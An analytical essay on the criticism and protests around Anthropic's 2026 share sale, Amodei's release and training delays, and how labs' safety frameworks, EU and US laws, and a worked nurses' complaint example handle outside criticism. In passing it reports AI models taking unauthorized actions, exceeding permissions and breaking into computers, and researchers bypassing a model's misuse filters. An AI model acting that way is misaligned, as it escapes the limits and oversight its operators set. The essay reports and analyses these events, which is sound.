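Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. The day before, a group of researchers, executives and academics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, while warning everyone else about the danger. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories that day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* later reported more than 1,000.

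The signatories disagree about a lot. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance as fast as possible. They could agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation for safety without agreeing on what the company should do, and the statement contains no request about any particular model.

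Outsiders can check some of the statement's charges. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in February Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and the company's published policy shows the change. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York that it claimed to support. That allegation is harder to judge, because a company can ask for an amendment either to weaken a law or to make it workable. Nobody can yet check the main charge, that Anthropic's research could lead to a system beyond human control.

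On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices. Their main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that members of a second group, Stop AI, then sat in front of the entrance, and that police arrested four of them.

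Eleven days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was slowing down in several ways. News reports tended to conflate two of them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and Scripps News report that the six-week delay was to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, which Anthropic had moved from November to January. The pause on general release is a separate decision about other models, and Amodei gave no end date for it.

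Amodei gave different reasons for pausing releases and delaying pretraining. Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. It delayed pretraining mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused that delay. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

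These reasons are plausible. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters within days of its launch in June, so Anthropic had good reason to want better ones. It had also begun to slow down well before the protest. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, start of September 2026) reports that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that they had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

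Anthropic's changes don't closely match the protesters' demands. Coxon wanted the company to seek a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones, and Amodei continued to describe halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". Better filters against misuse were not among the main demands of the statement or the rally.

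The order of events may also support Amodei's account. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to him, reports that Anthropic's investor prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in late October, three weeks before the protest. The site is a weak source, but the prospectus is public, so the claim can be checked. If the report is right, the November protest can't have caused the training delay. The protest could still have affected how Amodei presented the delay, or the separate pause on releases, which he said had begun "recently". Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to everyone earlier in November.

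But criticism began before November, and Anthropic had several other reasons to appear careful. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six incidents between July and September in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, tried to, or led a company to cancel a launch. Anthropic's models caused one of them. Democrats had just won control of the House of Representatives in an election marked by anger at AI companies, and their leader had promised to regulate the industry. A company that expects new rules may want to show that it already follows them.

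Investors also liked the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. That is roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. Amodei called the delays costly, and they probably did cost Anthropic sales, but shareholders seem to have thought the news as a whole was good for the company. This doesn't show that he made the decision for their benefit, but it does mean that nobody can use the cost of the delay as proof that Anthropic was sincere. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker gave a less flattering explanation, that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint.

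In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes that reputation changes what companies do. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If that is true of Anthropic's rivals, it is probably true of Anthropic too. An employee who is thinking of leaving, as Coxon did, may have more influence than 100 protesters on the pavement, without the public ever hearing about it.

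Some criticism may also never reach the public. The Center for AI Safety claims that people linked to Anthropic provide most of the money for AI safety research, and that researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. The Center was campaigning against Anthropic when it wrote this, and it gave no examples. But if the claim is even partly right, the years of little public criticism before November 2026 were poor evidence that experts approved of Anthropic's conduct.

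Pressure and assessment can also work together, which makes it harder to tell which caused a decision. Suppose Anthropic's staff found in October that the filters blocked 90% of dangerous requests, and managers had to decide whether that was enough. If they decided it wasn't, they could honestly cite the test result, even though they might have accepted 90% in a year without protests, break-ins or an election. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing because circumstances force it to, "in ways that are not obvious".

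To tell whether Anthropic paused releases because of its own assessment or because of public pressure, outsiders would need to know what standard it had set for its filters, when, and how the filters scored. If the company had written down a requirement of 95% in August and measured 90% in October, its assessment would be enough to explain the pause. If it had raised the requirement on 20 November, pressure would be a much better explanation. Anthropic could publish those dates and figures without revealing how the filters work. It could also say in advance what result would end the pause, so that people could check whether it resumed releases because the filters had improved or because the criticism had died down.

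## How release policies take in outside criticism

Written rules for handling outside criticism would make it easier to tell whether a test or a protest caused a company's decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, but none of these frameworks requires the company to consider public complaints before it releases a model. Criticism mostly reaches decision-makers through people the company chooses to consult.

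### Which risks can block a release

The frameworks cover only extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI systems without human help. A danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Wrong eviction deadlines would not be severe enough to count.

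OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 because it thought the risk didn't fit these criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing. Persuasion is close to what many ethicists worry about, so after its removal the framework covered even less of their criticism.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. Anthropic leaves its other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's slightly broader list covered weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment and harmful manipulation, which was added that month. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, also concerns only severe risks.

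None of the frameworks treats embarrassment or public anger as a reason to withhold a model, as people who distrust backlash would want. But the frameworks also leave out most ethics-based criticism, including accurate complaints about bias or bad advice.

A company can hold a model back for a reason its framework doesn't list. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra largely because the model exceeded its permissions, and Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it may pause whenever it sees fit. A complaint about medical advice could therefore stop a release at either company, but only if somebody there decided to act on it.

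### Who decides and who reviews

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| When outsiders review the evidence | When OpenAI thinks it worthwhile and feasible | When a redacted report covers a very capable model, or a trust asks for it | "Where required or appropriate" |
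| Whether rivals' conduct can loosen the rule | Yes, on stated conditions | Yes, with extra approval | Partly: the 2025 version treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

Google DeepMind's wording on outsiders comes from its document *The Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tighter security in the latest version but calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement.

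In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds that partly date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the changes were not only a response to the Hugging Face break-in. When it announced on 1 September that Astra had met its Critical threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

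Anthropic's policy has the most detailed rules on outside review. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must commission a full external review of a report only if the report covers a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to ask for a review (Anthropic, 2026).

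Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income, and the trust must approve them. These rules should help prevent verdicts biased toward Anthropic, but the policy selects reviewers for their technical knowledge of dangerous abilities, so it leaves out people such as tenants and nurses.

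The review may also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic doesn't tie its Risk Reports to launches, and a reviewer has 30 days to comment after receiving one. The company says it will try to have the review finished before its board considers the report, and it calls the arrangement an experiment.

Anthropic may be close to the point at which its policy requires external review. A model passes the threshold if, for example, AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. The non-profit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to KTVU, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and attributed much of this to help from AI. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, which concerns capabilities in general. In November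 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to an AI-written summary in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that was the part about automated research, Anthropic now has to get an outside review whenever it heavily redacts a report.

Anthropic's policy gives employees a much better way to report violations than it gives outsiders. If an employee reports, anonymously or not, that the company has broken the policy, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives a summary every quarter. The policy does not promise an investigation to a charity with equally good evidence.

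Outside criticism has led Anthropic to change the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy. After the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, including the definition of doubled progress. Anthropic clarified both within six weeks and called the changes minor. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz made the more basic objection that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time and is therefore asking people to trust it. Anthropic's board must approve each change and the company must publish it, so critics can at least see what has changed.

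### When rivals behave worse

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

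Anthropic allows a similar argument but makes it harder to use without scrutiny. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. This partly addresses the concern that twenty companies could each call their own contribution to the risk negligible.

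Anthropic's rules can also become stricter because of what its competitors do. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors can make such a case and it can't yet. Outsiders will find these promises hard to enforce because Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead.

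### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. These duties are binding, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine companies that break them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

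The Code's Safety and Security chapter leaves more room for outside criticism than the companies' own frameworks do. It covers risks to public health and fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination could count. It tells developers to gather information about each risk from sources beyond the model and suggests eight methods, such as studying past incidents and incident databases, interviewing experts, and consulting communities about a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups.

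However, the Code offers these methods only as examples, so a developer could read the research and search the web without ever speaking to an affected person. The requirement for outside testing is firmer. A developer must have independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

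The Code is strongest on harm that has already happened. Signatories are supposed to look for serious incidents beyond their own records, in sources such as news reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easy for users and others to report problems. They have 10 days to tell the EU's AI Office about a death linked to a model, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A journalist's article about a death could therefore start a legal process, but only after the release.

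California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers events such as a dangerous loss of control over a model, so bad medical advice would rarely qualify. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but the act doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for yearly audits from 2030. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

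These laws draw heavily on the companies' own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions (OpenAI, 2026).

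### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for frontier models to be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, aircraft and medicines are, and for the government to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay proposed compulsory tests run by government agencies or by independent organisations they license. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and the government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities.

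InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic also wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own trial period is only 14 days. Under his proposal, states could set stricter rules than the federal government, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Liability matters for critics because it lets people go to court over harms that no tester thought of, as the families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o have done.

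Amodei's plan would take some judgement away from companies, but none of his five principles requires consulting the people a model affects. Embedded evaluators could check a critic's claim much better than any outsider can, if somebody passed it on to them.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics think they don't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams, 2026). Six large technology companies have accepted outside auditors under the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out would be enough to endanger the public.

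### Earlier proposals for an independent board

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by researchers at Stanford University, raised the idea of a staged release board well before any of these rules existed. The board would mean that a developer wasn't the only judge of each step in a staged release.

In May 2022, Percy Liang and three Stanford colleagues proposed a review board for model releases in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. A developer would submit a proposal to the board, which would consider what to release, to whom and how. They wanted the research community to agree on norms because each developer was setting its own policy. The large developers still make their own release decisions in 2026. The weakness of a voluntary board is that the company most eager to release a model has the least reason to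 submit it for review.

### One criticism, step by step

The frameworks and the Code contain most of what a company would need to handle a criticism properly. In a hypothetical case, a company is three weeks from launching a general chatbot and has given some clinics an early version. A nurses' association reports that the chatbot recommends unsafe doses when parents ask in Somali how much paracetamol to give a child.

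1. Record the claim. The company writes it down in a form that a test could prove wrong: the chatbot gives unsafe doses more often in Somali than in English. It notes the version and the nurses' evidence, which is six unsafe answers to 40 questions. It then gives the nurses a reference number and a date for a reply. Anthropic already promises to investigate and document reports from its staff, and the company could extend the same treatment to outsiders.

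2. Try to reproduce it. The company hires two clinicians who speak both languages and have no stake in the launch. They ask the same 400 questions in each language and find 24 unsafe answers in Somali, or 6%, and two in English, or 0.5%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The nurses' own rate was 15%, probably because they tried questions that had already caused trouble, but they were right about the fault.

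3. Estimate severity and marginal risk. The company expects 20,000 such questions a month in Somali, which at 6% means 1,200 unsafe answers. If one parent in ten acts on the answer without checking it, 120 children a month will get an unsafe dose. The company's current chatbot gives unsafe answers 4% of the time, so if every parent would otherwise use that, 80 children would get an unsafe dose anyway and the launch would add 40. But if half the parents would otherwise phone a nurse and get the right dose, the current chatbot would harm only 40, and the launch would add 80.

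4. Consider remedies short of withholding. The company could launch without Somali, delay for a month to retrain the model, or add a filter that sends parents who ask about doses to a table that clinicians have checked. If the filter catches 95% of the questions, about 60 unsafe answers will remain and six children a month will get an unsafe dose. That is far fewer than with the current chatbot, on either estimate. The filter wouldn't be enough if the company planned to publish the weights.

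5. Decide. Before seeing the results, the company had set a standard that unsafe medical answers in any language it advertises must not exceed 0.5%. The filter brings the rate down to 0.3%, so the company launches on time with the filter on. It will remove the filter only after a retrained model answers 600 new questions without an unsafe dose. By the rule of three, the true rate would then be no higher than about 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

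6. Publish the reasons. The company publishes the claim, the test results, both estimates of marginal risk, the names of the people who decided, and what would make them reconsider. It keeps some of the test questions secret so that nobody can train the next model to pass that particular test. If the nurses disagree, the company publishes their reply alongside its own account.

The company has to find out what Somali-speaking parents do now when a child is ill, and the nurses are probably the best people to ask. It does not have to determine whether the nurses are hostile or how many people have shared their report.

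### Where a moral objection enters

Suppose the nurses also accuse the company of training the chatbot, without patients' consent, on recordings of their calls with interpreters. The company should record this as a separate claim in the first step, and its staff can check whether the recordings are in the training data. As with the tenants' forum posts, an estimate of harm can't settle the objection, so the third step doesn't apply.

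The objection should go straight to the fourth step, where the possible remedies are permission, payment or retraining. The fifth step then requires people who can judge claims about rights, and a clinician's skill at checking doses doesn't qualify her to do that. A panel that included some of the patients could recommend a remedy, and the company would have to accept it or explain in writing why not.

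A second moral objection is that even with a filter, Somali speakers unfairly get a worse product than English speakers, who can discuss doses freely. Somali-speaking parents might accept this for a few months but not for years. The company could ask a group of them to help set the 0.5% standard and a deadline for removing the filter.

### Capture and flooding

The company could follow all six steps and still get the answer it wanted. It could leave out awkward claims, hire clinicians who hope for more work, or choose the baseline that makes the launch look harmless. In the example, changing the baseline alone cuts the added harm from 80 children to 40. The company could also set its standard after seeing the results.

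Some of Anthropic's rules could limit this. An independent body could approve the reviewers, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does, and the reviewers could be free to publish their disagreements. Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its own procedures. If the company in the example did the same and kept a public log of every claim, the third party could pick 50 rejected claims at random and check whether the reasons for rejecting them were sound.

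Campaigners could abuse the procedure too. A group that wanted to stop a launch could send 5,000 complaints in the final week, most of them written by a chatbot, and demand an investigation of each. A rival company could secretly do the same. The lab should group the complaints by what they allege, so that 4,900 copies of one letter count as one claim. It should then test the claims that describe the most serious harm and come with an example its staff can reproduce.

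Asking for a repeatable example could exclude the people the company most needs to hear from. A parent who speaks Somali and little English may not save a conversation or know which version of the chatbot she used. The company could accept reports by telephone in Somali and have its own staff look for a repeatable example. This costs money, but a stricter form would mainly keep out such parents, since campaigners could complete it with a chatbot's help at no extra cost.

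The company also needs a rule for when complaints can delay a launch, because campaigners could otherwise keep delaying it by sending new, untested ones. A complaint about a hosted chatbot could delay the launch only once testers had reproduced the fault and found it worse than the published standard, because the company could still fix or withdraw the chatbot afterwards. Before publishing weights, the company should finish checking every serious claim received by an announced closing date, even if the checks delay the release.
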